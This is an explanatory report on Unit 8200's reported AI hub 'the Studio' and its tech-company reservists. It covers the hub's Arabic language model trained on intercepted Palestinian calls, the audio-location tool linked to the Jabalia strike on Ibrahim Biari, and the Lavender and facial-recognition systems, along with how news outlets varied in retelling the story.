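# "The Studio": Unit 8200's AI Hub and Its Reservists from Google, Meta and Microsoft

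## What the New York Times reported about the Studio

"The Studio" is the reported name of an innovation hub at Unit 8200, the Israeli military unit that intercepts and analyses communications. According to the New York Times, soldiers in the unit worked on artificial-intelligence tools for the war in Gaza with reservists, some of whom worked at companies such as Google, Meta and Microsoft.

The claim comes from Sheera Frenkel and Natan Odenheimer's *Israel’s A.I. Experiments in Gaza War Raise Ethical Concerns* (2025), which the newspaper published on 25 April. Beyond the hub, the article covers the AI tools that the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) brought into the war, how quickly it did so, and the mistakes that followed. Other outlets' accounts of the article usually give the hub a sentence or two. The fullest is Ynetnews' *How IDF's Unit 8200 leverages AI to enhance targeted strikes, locate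 hostages*, which describes the Studio as a place that Unit 8200 established to adapt AI technologies quickly to military needs.

Frenkel and Odenheimer interviewed nine senior Israeli and American security officials, by Ynetnews's count, and named none of them. Not all nine confirmed every claim. The Jerusalem Post, an Israeli daily whose summary attributes claims more precisely, cites four Israeli officials for the claim that Israel cleared AI technology for use immediately after the Hamas attacks of 7 October 2023. Three Israeli and American officials told the reporters that mistaken identifications by these tools had sometimes led to civilian deaths. The summary attributes the claim about tech workers to "three people", without making clear who they are or whether they are among the nine. Apart from any company or military reply, the only person The Jerusalem Post quotes by name from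 the article is Hadas Lorber, a former senior director at Israel's National Security Council who now heads an institute for responsible AI. In the passage quoted, Lorber discussed the ethics of the technology and did not mention the hub.

This sourcing is fairly good for a story about a secret unit, but it gives outsiders no way to check the part about the Studio.

### Conscripts, reservists and the unit

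Unit 8200 is part of Israel's Military Intelligence Directorate, though The Jerusalem Post mistakenly treats the two as the same thing. People often compare the unit to the US National Security Agency, but its staff are much younger. Most are conscripts aged 18 to 21, and because they leave after a few years, the unit picks recruits who learn fast.

Israel drafts most of its Jewish citizens at 18, along with Druze men. Men serve two and a half to three years, and women about two. Many then stay in the reserves, some into their forties, and the army can recall them for a few weeks in an ordinary year and for months in a war. Veterans of Unit 8200 have founded many Israeli technology companies, including Check Point and Wiz, and Google, Meta and Microsoft all employ engineers in the country. So someone can learn signals intelligence at 19, take a job at Google at 28 and return to the unit at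 32 without anyone at Google having arranged it.

After 7 October, Israel, a country of fewer than ten million people, called up roughly 360,000 reservists. The month before the New York Times article, +972 Magazine published *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*, based on a joint investigation with the Hebrew site Local Call and the Guardian. It reports that the call-up led experts from private industry to enlist in Unit 8200. One security source said they brought knowledge previously "accessible only to a very exclusive group of companies worldwide".

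An earlier +972 Magazine investigation, by a different team of reporters, also found that Unit 8200 drew on reservists from Google, Meta and Microsoft, though it did not mention the Studio. It is hard to say how much confidence this adds to the Times article, because both teams relied on anonymous security sources and some of the same people may have talked to both.

The unit already had experience with AI when these reservists arrived. About eighteen months before the war, *How Artificial Intelligence Is Transforming Israeli Intelligence Collection* (Siman-Tov, 2022) described Unit 8200 as the leader of the Israeli military's move to machine learning.

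### The tools, and which of them came from the Studio

The accounts of the article describe four main tools.

- An audio tool estimated a caller's location from background sounds in an intercepted call, and Israeli intelligence used it first against a Hamas commander, Ibrahim Biari, and later in the search for hostages.
- Facial-recognition software tried to match blurred or partly hidden faces to known identities, including faces filmed at temporary crossings between northern and southern Gaza.
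- Lavender, a system that the military built before the war, scored how likely a person was to belong to a militant group and helped it choose airstrike targets.
- A large language model for Arabic (a program trained on a great deal of text to predict and produce language) ran a chatbot that let analysts search and question messages, social media posts and other Arabic material.

The Week, an Indian news magazine, also mentions drones that use AI to follow suspects from a distance. But its article mixes Frenkel and Odenheimer's findings with those of the Associated Press and the Washington Post, and does not make clear which newsroom reported the drones.

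Only the Arabic model has a clear link to the Studio. Ynetnews calls it one of the tools the Studio developed but names no others. It also reports that "many" of the wartime innovations came out of work between Unit 8200 and people from the tech companies, but a project could involve a Microsoft reservist without involving the Studio. The accounts don't list the Studio's projects.

The dates make it less likely that the Studio played a large role in two of the tools. Lavender existed before the war. The audio tool used technology that was about ten years old, and engineers in Unit 8200 added AI to it shortly before the strike on Biari on 31 October 2023. If the unit created the Studio in response to the war, the hub was at most three and a half weeks old by then. Neither Ynetnews nor The Jerusalem Post describes those engineers as members of the Studio or as reservists.

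+972 Magazine reported that Unit 8200 began work on a large Arabic model before October 2023 and that the reservists joined when the project was already under way. This is very probably the same model the Times described. If so, either the Studio is older than the war or it took over a project that others had started. A founding date for the Studio would settle the question.

### What the military has confirmed

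No such date is public. No Israeli official appears to have confirmed the hub's name, size or commander on the record, in Hebrew or English.

An IDF spokeswoman told Frenkel and Odenheimer that the military was committed to using such technology lawfully and responsibly, according to The Jerusalem Post. That answer neither confirms nor denies the existence of a hub. The Week prints a longer and more combative statement, in which the IDF says that AI tools produce more targets faster without a loss of accuracy. That statement concerns AI targeting in general, and the magazine does not say who received it, so it may not be a reply to the New York Times.

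Israeli officers sometimes talk openly about AI in Unit 8200, so the silence about the Studio is not simply due to a blanket rule against doing so. Israel Defense's *IDF used artificial intelligence to expose Hamas commanders, says top IDF commander* covers a talk at Tel Aviv University by an officer identified only as Colonel Yoav, whom it introduces as commander of the unit's Artificial Intelligence Center. Yoav said the IDF had used an AI system to identify commanders of Hamas missile units during the fighting in Gaza in 2021. The center might be the Studio's parent, its predecessor or a separate office; the public record does not connect the two.

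Two other Israeli bodies are easily confused with the Studio. In January 2025, Greenberg (2025) reported in *Israel creates hub to hasten military AI, autonomy research* on a hub that Israel had announced openly and that officials linked to autonomous weapons. Nothing ties that hub to the Studio, which is secret and part of Unit 8200. The other body, the AIDF, came later. According to *Israeli Army Stands Up AI Division as Military AI Innovations Increase*, it starts with about 100 members, and commanders in the military's computing and communications branch set it up after noticing that civilian reservists often already had solutions to the IDF's technical problems. The reported idea behind the Studio is similar, but the AIDF belongs to a different branch, and according to the same article, Unit 8200 had previously handled much of the military's AI work. The figure of 100 members applies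 only to the AIDF, and no figure exists for the Studio.

### How the story changed in retelling

Most people who have read about the Studio have read a summary of the New York Times article, and the summaries disagree. All Israel News' *Israel’s use of AI on the battlefield* retells a report about the article by the Israeli broadcaster Kan News. Israel Noticias published a version in Spanish.

| Account | Who set up the hub | Who worked on the tools | Tools linked to the hub |
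|---|---|---|---|
| Ynetnews | Unit 8200 | The unit and "tech professionals" | The Arabic model |
| The Jerusalem Post | Hub not mentioned | Unit 8200 soldiers and reservists | None |
| All Israel News | Unit 8200 | Active-duty soldiers and reservists | AI systems in general |
| The Week | The reservists | The unit and reservists | None by name |
| Israel Noticias | Described as a joint project | The unit and reservists | Facial recognition and the Arabic chatbot |

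The Week reported that reservists founded the hub, while Ynetnews and All Israel News reported that the army did. The Week is very likely wrong. The other two agree even though they came to the New York Times article by different routes, and it would be odd for recalled soldiers to set up their own office inside an intelligence unit. A reservist may have suggested the hub, but no account mentions this, and The Week claimed more than that. The error matters because a hub founded by employees of Google and Microsoft sounds much more like a corporate venture than one founded by the army.

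Israel Noticias says facial recognition and the chatbot came from the Studio. None of the other accounts ties facial recognition to the hub. The Spanish version also overstates how well the technology worked. It says the software identified people with partly covered faces, but Ynetnews reports that the system struggled with covered faces, which led Israeli forces to arrest and question Palestinians by mistake. It also says the audio tool found Biari's exact location, where Ynetnews says "likely".

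All Israel News reports the facts about the hub well enough but omits the Times article's main concern. Frenkel and Odenheimer's summary line warns that the technologies "have sometimes led to fatal consequences". All Israel News leaves out the misidentifications and presents AI as a way of sparing civilians, with a favourable comparison to Ukraine and Afghanistan that it credits to unnamed "analysts".

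The most common summary of the story, that the Studio was "staffed by reservists from Google, Meta and Microsoft", has some basis but says more than the New York Times reported. It also leaves out the regular soldiers. The Jerusalem Post and All Israel News both report that serving soldiers worked with the reservists, and the soldiers were quite possibly the majority. Ynetnews doesn't mention that the "tech professionals" were on reserve duty, so its readers could easily conclude that Unit 8200 was collaborating with civilians, or with the companies themselves.

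The shorthand also makes examples look like a complete list. Several of the accounts introduce the three company names with "such as" or "like", and The Jerusalem Post names only two, leaving out Meta. At least one other company had employees among the reservists who worked on the Arabic model. Ori Goshen, co-founder of the Israeli language-model company AI21 Labs, confirmed to +972 Magazine that AI21 employees had taken part during their reserve duty. This on-the-record confirmation from a named executive is better evidence than anything published about individual employees of the three American companies, yet the retellings hardly mention AI21. The Guardian's version of the same investigation, in an extract reproduced in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Israeli military reservists using expertise gained at Google, Meta and Microsoft*, describes only "some" of the private-sector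 experts as coming from major US tech companies, but the headline omits that qualification.

The accounts describe the army recalling its own former soldiers, although the word "from" can suggest that the companies sent them. Google, the only one of the three to comment, said that its employees' reserve duty had no connection to the company. The accounts give no numbers, so the reported sentence would be true whether there were three engineers, one from each company, or three hundred.

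## The Arabic language model built from intercepted conversations

Three Israeli security sources who knew about the development of Unit 8200's Arabic model confirmed its existence to +972 Magazine and its partners, whose investigation appeared on 6 March 2025. The evidence that the unit built the model therefore does not depend on the New York Times. Yuval Abraham, one of the reporters, said in a later +972 Magazine podcast, *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide*, that he generally wants at least three sources for a claim that rests on testimony alone, and often four or five. The claim that the model exists just meets that standard, but the best-known detail about it, the amount of training data, comes from a single source.

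In 2024 Chaked Roger Joseph Sayedoff gave a talk about the model at DefenseML, a conference in Tel Aviv, and few people noticed. +972 Magazine describes Sayedoff as an intelligence officer who presented himself as the project's lead. The Jerusalem Post, in its account of the Guardian's side of the investigation, calls him a former officer who had been part of the work. No recording of the talk appears to be public, so outsiders depend on the reporters' quotations, none of which mentions the Studio. Nobody who worked at the hub has publicly described it in the same way.

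### Why the unit built its own model

According to Sayedoff, the military formed an intelligence team to look for uses of ChatGPT's technology after OpenAI released the chatbot in November 2022. The team's first ideas were ambitious. Sayedoff recalled imagining AI agents that would replace every intelligence officer, read all of Israel's intelligence every five minutes and predict the next terrorist. The team made little progress at first.

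One obstacle was access. Unit 8200 asked OpenAI for direct access to its model, and OpenAI refused. It also refused to let the unit install the model on its internal, offline system. Anyone who uses ChatGPT in the ordinary way sends each question to OpenAI's servers and gets the answer back from them. An intelligence agency that did so would hand a foreign company its questions, along with any secret material it included in them. To keep everything inside, the unit needed a copy of a model that it could run on its own machines. (The army later bought access to OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud.)

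OpenAI's refusal was one of the reasons the unit built its own model, but the title of StrategyPage's *Israel Militarizes ChatGPT* (2025) implies that the unit converted OpenAI's product. The same article says that the unit's models "knew what everyone in the West Bank was doing", whereas the original source had said only that such technology gave him more tools for finding out.

The other obstacle was Arabic itself. Schools, newspapers and officials across the Arab world use Modern Standard Arabic, but nobody grows up speaking it at home. People speak regional dialects with their own grammar and much of their own vocabulary. "What do you want?" is *madha turid* in the standard language and *shu biddak* in Palestinian Arabic. Sayedoff said existing language models could handle only the standard form. This was slightly overstated, because academic researchers had already trained smaller models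 on Arabic tweets, many of them in dialect, but the general problem was real. *Arab World Regional Special Section*, a collection on computing in the region, notes that developers of Arabic models often translate English datasets because there is too little digital Arabic to train a large model. Those translations don't teach a model how Palestinians talk to each other on the phone.

The gap has since narrowed. In *Talking your language*, Arafa (2026) reports on Jais 3, a civilian model for Arabic dialects from a university in Abu Dhabi and the company Inception42. A military starting today would have a better base than Unit 8200 had in 2023.

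### The training data

Unit 8200 trained the model on phone calls and text messages, mostly between Palestinians, from its enormous archive of intercepted conversations. According to The Jerusalem Post, the model also covered Lebanese dialects and the military vocabulary of armed groups, and the officers first had to gather the unit's spoken Arabic in one place. Sayedoff said they had aimed at "collecting all the data the State of Israel has ever had in Arabic".

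Training adjusts a language model to better predict the next word in a text, so it does not matter whether the speaker is a militant or a parent. One security source gave +972 Magazine the example of a caller who says they are waiting by the school and tells someone to come outside. An analyst would discard that call, but the source called such material "gold" for training. The project therefore gave the unit a reason to keep conversations that had no intelligence value.

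Most retellings repeat the figure of 100 billion words, but +972 Magazine says that the unit obtained those words "in part" through surveillance, and rough arithmetic suggests that the qualification matters. The investigation refers to millions of intercepted conversations. Ten million calls of three minutes each, at 150 words a minute, come to 4.5 billion words, less than 5 per cent of the total. To reach 100 billion, the unit would need more than 200 million such calls. Either the archive was far larger than "millions" suggests, or most of the words came from somewhere else, perhaps from messages, captured documents or ordinary websites.

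Unit 8200 probably adapted an existing open model, one that anyone can download and run offline, because 100 billion words is too little text to train a large model from scratch. That takes tens of trillions of words, according to *Does Israel Need a National Language Model?*, a 2025 paper from INSS, a Tel Aviv security think tank, so the unit had at most about 1 per cent of what it would have needed. Developers with less text can take an existing model and train it further on their own language. One Israeli team did this for Hebrew with about 50 billion words, half as many as Unit 8200 had, and the result outperformed much larger models. No report names the model Unit 8200 started from, and neither Sayedoff's published remarks nor the anonymous sources confirm that the unit used one.

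### What the reservists added

+972 Magazine calls the reservists' arrival the project's turning point. Ori Goshen of AI21 Labs, whose employees were among the reservists, said a security agency can't use a service like ChatGPT, so it has to work out how to run AI on a system with no connection to other networks.

AI21 Labs was a good place to find such people because it had been training its own very large language models since 2021, which few companies had done. Published papers explained the principles, but companies kept much of the practice to themselves, including how to clean the data, spread the work over hundreds of processors and rescue a failing training run. Engineers who had done all this in their civilian jobs could save the unit months of trial and error. This is the most plausible account of what they contributed, though neither Goshen nor the anonymous sources described anyone's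 tasks.

The reservists may not deserve all the credit for the acceleration, because they arrived along with wartime urgency and money. Globes' *IDF restructures tech divisions* reports that the army tripled its stock of graphics processors, the chips used to train AI models, compared with the day before the Hamas attack. That report covers the military's computing branch, but if Unit 8200 also got more chips, some of the acceleration came from hardware rather than expertise from Google or AI21.

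### How the chatbot answers, and how it goes wrong

A language model on its own can draw only on its training data and can't reliably trace its output to a source in that data, which makes it a poor intelligence tool. So the IDF connected the chatbot to databases, and according to Ynetnews, analysts could then run complex searches across images and videos as well as text.

Nobody has published the design, but officers have explained how a different military chatbot works. Wullman's *Like ChatGPT, only secret* describes Genie, which the army's computing branch built for command centres. Genie uses a method called retrieval-augmented generation. In the usual version of this method, software turns each stored item into a long list of numbers, and items with similar meanings get similar numbers. It does the same to the analyst's question, finds the best matches, and passes them to the language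 model with the question. The model then writes its answer from that material. Genie answers only from approved sources and gives references, but the captain in charge told Wullman that accuracy was the biggest challenge.

Goshen's example of a useful question was whether two people had ever met. Suppose an analyst asks this, and the only evidence is a phone call in which the two arrange to have coffee. The transcription may get a name wrong. The search may miss the call because the speakers used a slang word for the café. Even with a perfect transcript, the model may write that they met when the call shows only that they planned to. Goshen conceded that such models often produce answers that make no sense, which the industry calls hallucination.

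Ynetnews reported that the chatbot sometimes returned pictures of pipes when analysts wanted weapons. This was probably because image search works by resemblance, and a metal pipe looks much like a launch tube. The chatbot also missed modern slang and what Ynetnews called "translated words from English to Arabic", which probably means English words written in Arabic letters. Officers who specialised in dialects had to refine the system.

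The slang is a more serious problem than the pipes. An analyst who gets a picture of pipes can see what it shows, but if a search misses a message because of one slang word, the analyst never learns that the message exists.

The unit had faced this problem before. In late 2024, a Washington Post investigation cited two former senior military leaders who said an internal audit of some of the military's AI systems for Arabic had found that the systems failed to understand key slang words and phrases. Another source described an older difficulty with *batikh*, "watermelon", which Hamas members often used as code for a bomb. The software couldn't distinguish coded conversations from ones about fruit, and analysts didn't want to review every mention of watermelons. Training on real phone calls should help a good deal with slang, which formal texts leave out, but less with code words, which people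 choose because they sound ordinary. No outsider has tested the new model on either.

The new chatbot still needed people who knew Arabic dialects, but the same investigation reported that Unit 8200 had cut its Arabic specialists in the years before the war, as its leaders shifted their focus to engineering. Yossi Sariel, who commanded the unit from 2021, had predicted in a book that technology could replace 80 per cent of foreign-language analysts within five years.

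Arabic speakers also serve as a safeguard. Many Israeli officers read intercepts only after machine translation, and the military says that someone who knows Arabic is supposed to check the result. One intelligence officer reported seeing targeting mistakes that relied on wrong translations into Hebrew, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Nothing connects those mistakes to the new model. OpenAI's transcription model Whisper can also introduce errors by making up text that no one said, according to an Associated Press investigation carried by the Manila Bulletin. +972 Magazine reports that the unit's smaller language models are attractive partly because commanders can use them to read raw intelligence without knowing Arabic or waiting for the unit's language centres. The more the army uses its tools this way, the less likely an Arabic speaker is to catch an error.

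### When did the model come into use?

After an Israeli airstrike in Beirut killed Hezbollah leader Hassan Nasrallah on 27 September 2024, the chatbot analysed reactions in Arabic-speaking countries, according to Ynetnews's account of the Times article. But the March investigation found that the unit was still training the model in the second half of 2024, and the reporters couldn't establish whether anyone had started using it.

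The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. The March reporters said only that they didn't know whether the model had been used. The second half of 2024 began in July, so training could have finished before the strike. The model could also have been used before training finished, because developers save copies during training and can use one while they keep improving another.

The reported task would also suit an unfinished system. An analyst who wants to know how people in Beirut or Amman are reacting to the news needs a general picture, and one misread post hardly changes it. The sources in the March investigation were worried about the system answering questions about particular people under Israeli rule, where a single misread message could lead to an arrest. A cautious unit might well allow the first use while holding back the second.

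The chatbot may also have run on some other model in September 2024, and the officials or the reporters may have conflated the two. Ynetnews says that the IDF built the chatbot on the large model, but it is summarizing a newspaper article, which is weak evidence on a technical point. Most likely, the unit put an early version to limited use by about the end of September 2024, though even that rests on one newspaper's anonymous officials.

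Later reporting describes other Israeli military AI but doesn't settle the matter. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Israeli officials described a new, classified AI platform that searches intelligence for clues to the lives and movements of Iran's leaders. This is close to what Unit 8200 wanted from its chatbot, but the targets speak Persian, and nothing in the officials' description points to the Arabic model. In Ynet's *Shaping the new battlefield*, a senior officer says that the IDF already uses AI agents in some systems that it won't disclose. One of those systems could contain the Arabic model, but they could also all be unrelated to it.

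Asharq Al-Awsat's *Israel Deploys AI Agents Across Multiple Fronts* describes an army system that records and transcribes "all wireless communications". This probably refers to the army's own radio traffic rather than intercepted conversations, since the system's purpose is to show commanders where their forces are and what is happening to them. The new AI Division that Globes describes also develops language models, but it trains them on combat, logistics and personnel data. There seems to be no public evidence that anyone has used the Arabic model to select a person for arrest or attack.

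### The privacy objection and the IDF's answer

Zach Campbell, a surveillance researcher at Human Rights Watch, told the reporters that Unit 8200 took highly personal information from people who were not suspected of a crime and used it to train a tool that could later help establish suspicion. Nadim Nashif, director of the Palestinian digital rights group 7amleh, called the practice a continuing violation of Palestinians' rights and said that Israel was using them as laboratory subjects.

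Signals intelligence has always swept up innocent people's calls, but training language models gives an agency a reason to keep calls it could delete if it were only searching for suspects. A model that learns grammar from a call may do the speaker no further harm, but models can also repeat parts of their training text word for word, so a private remark could resurface in answer to an unrelated question. Nobody has reported this of the Arabic model.

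According to +972 Magazine, veterans of Unit 8200 testified more than a decade ago that they had monitored civilians with no link to armed groups in search of material for blackmail, such as debts, illnesses or sexual orientation. A chatbot that worked as intended could find such material in reply to a typed question, a task that once required a person to listen.

The smaller language models already in use suggest how the army could use this one. Sources told +972 Magazine that the army used them in the West Bank to find people who expressed anger at the occupation and to predict who might throw stones at soldiers. Israel can hold Palestinians there in administrative detention, without charge or trial and on secret evidence, for six months at a time. Several sources said that a vague suspicion was often enough to detain someone, so they worried less about the models' accuracy than about how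 many arrests the models made possible. One said that sometimes a division commander simply wanted 100 arrests a month.

Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official now at Oxford, said that a tool like this might detect threats that human analysts would miss, but that it also risked drawing false connections, with very serious consequences. American and British agencies are developing their own versions, but former security officials from both countries told the reporters that Israel's intelligence services were taking greater risks with AI than American and British agencies were. One former Western spy chief, quoted by The Jerusalem Post, said that Israel's use of Palestinian communications would not be acceptable elsewhere.

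The IDF declined to answer specific questions from the three outlets, citing the sensitivity of the subject. It said that professionals lead a "rigorous process" whenever it uses such tools, to make the intelligence as accurate as possible. Campbell's objection, however, would apply even to a model that made no mistakes. The IDF also told The Jerusalem Post that it uses a variety of methods against terrorism in the region and could not discuss how it processes information. The Guardian had asked how the unit would guard against errors and bias, and reportedly got no direct answer. In neither statement did the IDF deny that the model exists or that the unit trained it on intercepted calls.

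## The audio tool, the Biari strike and the older targeting systems

Unlike the Arabic model, the audio tool has a reported link to a particular attack, one of the best-known airstrikes of the war. On the afternoon of 31 October 2023, Israeli aircraft bombed a residential block in Jabalia, a crowded refugee camp in northern Gaza, to kill Ibrahim Biari. Biari commanded Hamas's battalion in central Jabalia, and Israel says he helped plan the 7 October attacks. The strike is well documented, but the account of the tool's part in it comes from three unnamed Israeli and American officials who spoke to the New York Times.

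### From a phone call to an area on a map

Israeli intelligence believed that Biari was hiding in tunnels. It could intercept his calls to other Hamas members but couldn't tell where he was calling from. According to Ynetnews, the audio tool worked out a likely location from sounds on the calls, such as sonic booms and airstrikes.

Nobody has published the tool's design, but it probably locates a caller by timing the sound of explosions. Israel knows where and when its bombs explode. Sound travels about 340 metres a second in air, so if a caller's phone picks up a blast three seconds after the explosion, the caller is about a kilometre away, somewhere on a circle around the crater. A second blast gives a second circle, which crosses the first at two points, and a third blast shows which point is right. The AI presumably helped pick faint blasts out of a noisy recording and match them to known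 explosions.

A tool like this would normally produce an area rather than an exact address. A phone network delays sound slightly, and a timing error of a tenth of a second moves the circle by 34 metres, which in Jabalia can mean a different building. If the caller is in a tunnel, the sound also passes through soil, where it travels at a different speed.

That fits other reporting on the strike. *Bomb the area, gas the tunnels*, a February 2025 investigation by +972 Magazine and Local Call, drew on interviews with 15 Israeli intelligence officers. It reports that the attack on Biari relied on a "polygon", a general estimate of where in a wide area the target might be. The investigation doesn't mention the audio tool, so the polygon may have come partly or wholly from other intelligence.

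### What people decided

Before the strike, somebody warned that the area was densely populated, and the military went ahead anyway. Ynetnews doesn't identify who gave the warning or who overrode it. It also says the area included "several office buildings", which is probably a slip. The UN human rights office's *Indiscriminate and disproportionate attacks during the conflict in Gaza* (2024) describes a residential block.

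One of +972 Magazine's sources, who took part in the operation, recalled the head of the targets branch in Israel's Southern Command saying that Biari was killing soldiers and that they had to "take him out already". The source said that the permitted number of civilian deaths was "around 300", though the calculation was imprecise, and that the chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, personally approved the strike after deliberating. The IDF told the magazine that claims it had approved an attack expected to kill hundreds of civilians were "baseless".

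An earlier New York Times investigation makes the source's account more believable, though it doesn't confirm the figure of 300. According to Israel Hayom's *NY Times report says IDF expanded civilian risk protocol after Oct 7* (2024), the army raised its limit on the number of civilian deaths it would risk in a strike from five to 20. Senior commanders occasionally approved strikes on Hamas leaders that they knew could endanger more than 100 civilians.

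People also chose the bombs. OHCHR concluded that the strike probably involved at least four 1,000-pound bombs, and it couldn't rule out 2,000-pound ones. Weapons experts who spoke to the Guardian thought the craters matched the larger size. An air force source told +972 Magazine that when planners knew a target's location only as a polygon on a map, they would "tile" that area with bunker-busters, which explode underground, so a less precise location required more bombs.

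IDF spokesmen blamed much of the destruction on the collapse of an underground tunnel complex, which they said had brought down the buildings above. One of them, Jonathan Conricus, told reporters, "We don't intend for the ground to collapse." But the army had reason to expect such collapses. Before a bombing campaign against Hamas's tunnels in May 2021, air force professionals had warned that bunker-busters might bring down whole buildings, according to +972 Magazine. Several residential buildings in Gaza City then collapsed, killing 44 civilians.

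The tool reportedly contributed an estimate of Biari's location. If the figure of 300 is right, the planners had accepted more than twice as many deaths as anyone later counted, so the civilian deaths in Jabalia did not result from a malfunction. A more precise estimate might have allowed them to use fewer bombs. But Israel had been unable to find Biari for weeks, so without the tool there might have been no strike that day.

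### The casualty figures

The usual figure for civilian deaths comes from Airwars, a British organisation that records civilian harm in wars. Its record, Airwars (2023), last updated in March 2025, gives 126 to 143. The record's text lists 68 children killed and its summary lists 69, which looks like a clerical error.

| Source | Civilians or people killed | Children among them | Militants killed |
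|---|---|---|---|
| Airwars | 126–143 civilians | 68 or 69 | 12–24 |
| OHCHR | 56 people verified, 43 more reported | 23 of the 56 | No figure |
| Director of the nearby Indonesian Hospital | 120 people | No figure | No figure |
| IDF | No figure | No figure | Biari and about 50 others |
| Hamas | No figure for civilians; says seven hostages died | No figure | Denies that a commander was there |

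The Airwars and UN death counts are closer than they look. OHCHR lists the deaths it verified separately from those it only received information about, and together they total 99. Airwars builds its count from local sources, including relatives' posts on social media, and has names for most of the dead. Where a source mentioned "children" without a number, Airwars counted two. It left out the 120 people whom Hamas officials still listed as missing two days later, and it included the seven hostages only in its upper estimate. It may also have included a few fighters by mistake, since a video shows one man on its list armed and in combat gear.

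Some reports give much higher totals because they combine two days. Israel bombed the same place again on 1 November, and the Gaza Health Ministry's figure of 195 dead covers both attacks.

The number of militants is much less certain. The Jerusalem Post reports that the IDF gave a figure of 50 in November 2023, after the Pentagon asked it to explain the thinking behind the strike. Airwars's lower range allows for IDF spokesmen's statements that "dozens" of fighters had died, so it is not an independent check on the IDF's figure. Even if that figure is right, the strike killed more than twice as many civilians as militants.

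OHCHR listed the strike as a possible indiscriminate attack, one that hits military targets and civilians without distinction. It argued that the presence of one commander, or even several fighters, does not make a whole neighbourhood a military target. On the day of the strike, CNN's Wolf Blitzer told IDF spokesman Richard Hecht that there were civilians in the camp. Hecht called this "the tragedy of war" and said Israel had been telling civilians for days to move south.

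### Did Biari die, and did the army review the strike?

Hamas denied at the time that any of its commanders had been in the camp. The IDF's account alone is not conclusive, because after the January 2025 ceasefire the IDF admitted that two other battalion commanders it had claimed to have killed, Haitham al-Hawajri and Hussein Fayad, were alive. It blamed incorrect intelligence.

Biari does not appear to have resurfaced in the same way, and the intelligence officers who criticised the strike to +972 Magazine did not suggest he had survived. He is probably dead, but no one seems to have confirmed it independently.

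The army has published nothing from its own review of the strike. When the New York Times article appeared, the Italian news agency Adnkronos reported that the military was examining the incident, and News Arena's *Israel deploys AI to target Hamas leaders, locate hostages* (2025) said the same. The IDF's *Criminal Investigation Decisions Regarding 5 Incidents* (2026), published sixteen months later, says that the military's fact-finding body has completed reviews of about 150 incidents from the war and passed them to prosecutors. It announces decisions in five, all involving the deaths of aid workers or medics, and none concerns Jabalia. The statement doesn't list the other incidents, so the strike could be among those still with prosecutors, or the review may not have reached them.

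### Who built the audio tool and Lavender

No public account identifies any of the Unit 8200 engineers who added AI to the audio tool as an employee of Google, Meta or Microsoft. Some of those engineers could have been recalled reservists, since the call-up began more than three weeks before the strike. +972 Magazine mentions that two reservists led a later operation against another commander, Ahmed Ghandour, but does not give their civilian jobs. That operation was run by the Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, not Unit 8200.

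Israeli intelligence later combined the tool with maps and images of the tunnel network to search for hostages, and two Israeli officers said that it became more accurate over time. No source says that reservists from the companies worked on the tool, but if they did, they had far more time to do so in this later period than before the strike.

The Washington Post's late 2024 investigation, carried by the NZ Herald, dates Lavender to 2020, three years before the wartime call-up. The Studio therefore did not create it, though reservists may have improved it during the war. Three people familiar with the military's systems told the Post that being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant or often changing phone numbers could raise a person's Lavender score. None of these details involves the Studio or the three companies.

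Lavender also probably had little to do with Biari. Ynetnews calls him "one of the key targets" right after describing Lavender's role in choosing targets, which could suggest that the software picked him. But Ynetnews also says the military designed Lavender to find lower-level militants. Israel already knew of Biari, whom it blamed for a part in a 2004 attack on the port of Ashdod that killed ten people. It needed his location, which Lavender's score could not provide.

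### Facial recognition at the crossings

Cameras at the temporary crossings inside Gaza sent high-resolution pictures of Palestinians to the facial-recognition system. Such systems usually raise an alert when a face is similar enough to one on a list of wanted people. A scarf or an injury leaves the system with less information about the face, which makes both missed and false matches more likely.

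Even a low error rate can produce many false matches in a large crowd. Suppose 100,000 people pass a camera, 50 of them are wanted, and the software wrongly flags one innocent person in a thousand. Even if it identifies all 50, it also flags about 100 innocent people, so two alerts in three are wrong. The real error rate is not public, and neither is the number of Palestinians whom soldiers arrested and questioned by mistake.

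The military also used facial recognition to find people whom Lavender had flagged. A soldier told the Washington Post that his colleagues obtained photographs of people in their homes and compared them with pictures of Hamas members in Lavender's database. The matches seemed accurate to him, but some soldiers were worried because nobody was checking whether the person was still active in the group. A correct match could therefore lead to an attack on someone who was no longer active. Some of the people in the photographs may also have been relatives.

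Nothing in the Post's account or in Ynetnews's connects either use to a reservist from the three companies.

### Officers' approval and the loosened checks

An intelligence official told the Washington Post that the IDF's "big data processing" systems don't make decisions on their own and that an officer must sign off on every recommendation. The IDF said the tools had, if anything, "minimised collateral damage" and made a human-led process more accurate.

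The sign-off rule may well exist, but it doesn't show how much an officer checks before signing. Before the war, analysts needed two pieces of intelligence from human sources to confirm a prediction from Lavender. Two people familiar with the work told the Post that the army reduced this to one at the start of the war. The soldier said that poorly trained troops in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people without corroborating the prediction. Another source said that sometimes the only thing to confirm was that the target was male.

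According to the Post's sources, the daily intelligence reports given to senior commanders did not show whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or a human source. A commander who didn't know that a recommendation came from software could hardly judge how far to trust it.

The claim about reduced harm is harder to assess. Better information can spare civilians, because an army that knows which building a commander is in has less reason to destroy the whole block. But the military also used software to estimate how many civilians were present, and the soldier described one crude version. In a campaign against about 50 buildings in northern Gaza, analysts used the phones connecting to a nearby cell tower to estimate how many people were still in a district, then divided that by the number who normally lived there. If the result was 25 per cent or less, the system showed a green light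 and the building could go to a commander for a decision. A family whose phones had run out of power would appear to have left, and young children had no phones to count.

The IDF has not published figures showing that AI has reduced civilian deaths per strike. The evidence of loosened checks concerns Lavender and the estimates of civilian presence, but no source describes what checks, if any, officers applied to the audio tool's estimate before they bombed Jabalia.

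## What the three companies said and what ties them to the work

Google was the only one of the three companies to answer reporters' questions about its reservists, and it gave much the same answer twice. When the Guardian asked in March 2025 about the experts who had joined Unit 8200 from private industry, Google said its employees' work as reservists was "not connected" to the company, according to an extract published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Meta and Microsoft declined to comment.

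In April, Google told the New York Times that it had employees who served as reservists in various countries, and that their reserve work had nothing to do with Google. Meta and Microsoft again declined to comment. *Israeli AI experiments in the Gaza war raise ethical concerns* (Erekat, 2025), which the Palestinian newspaper Al-Quds ran the day after the Times article, gives the fullest account of these replies.

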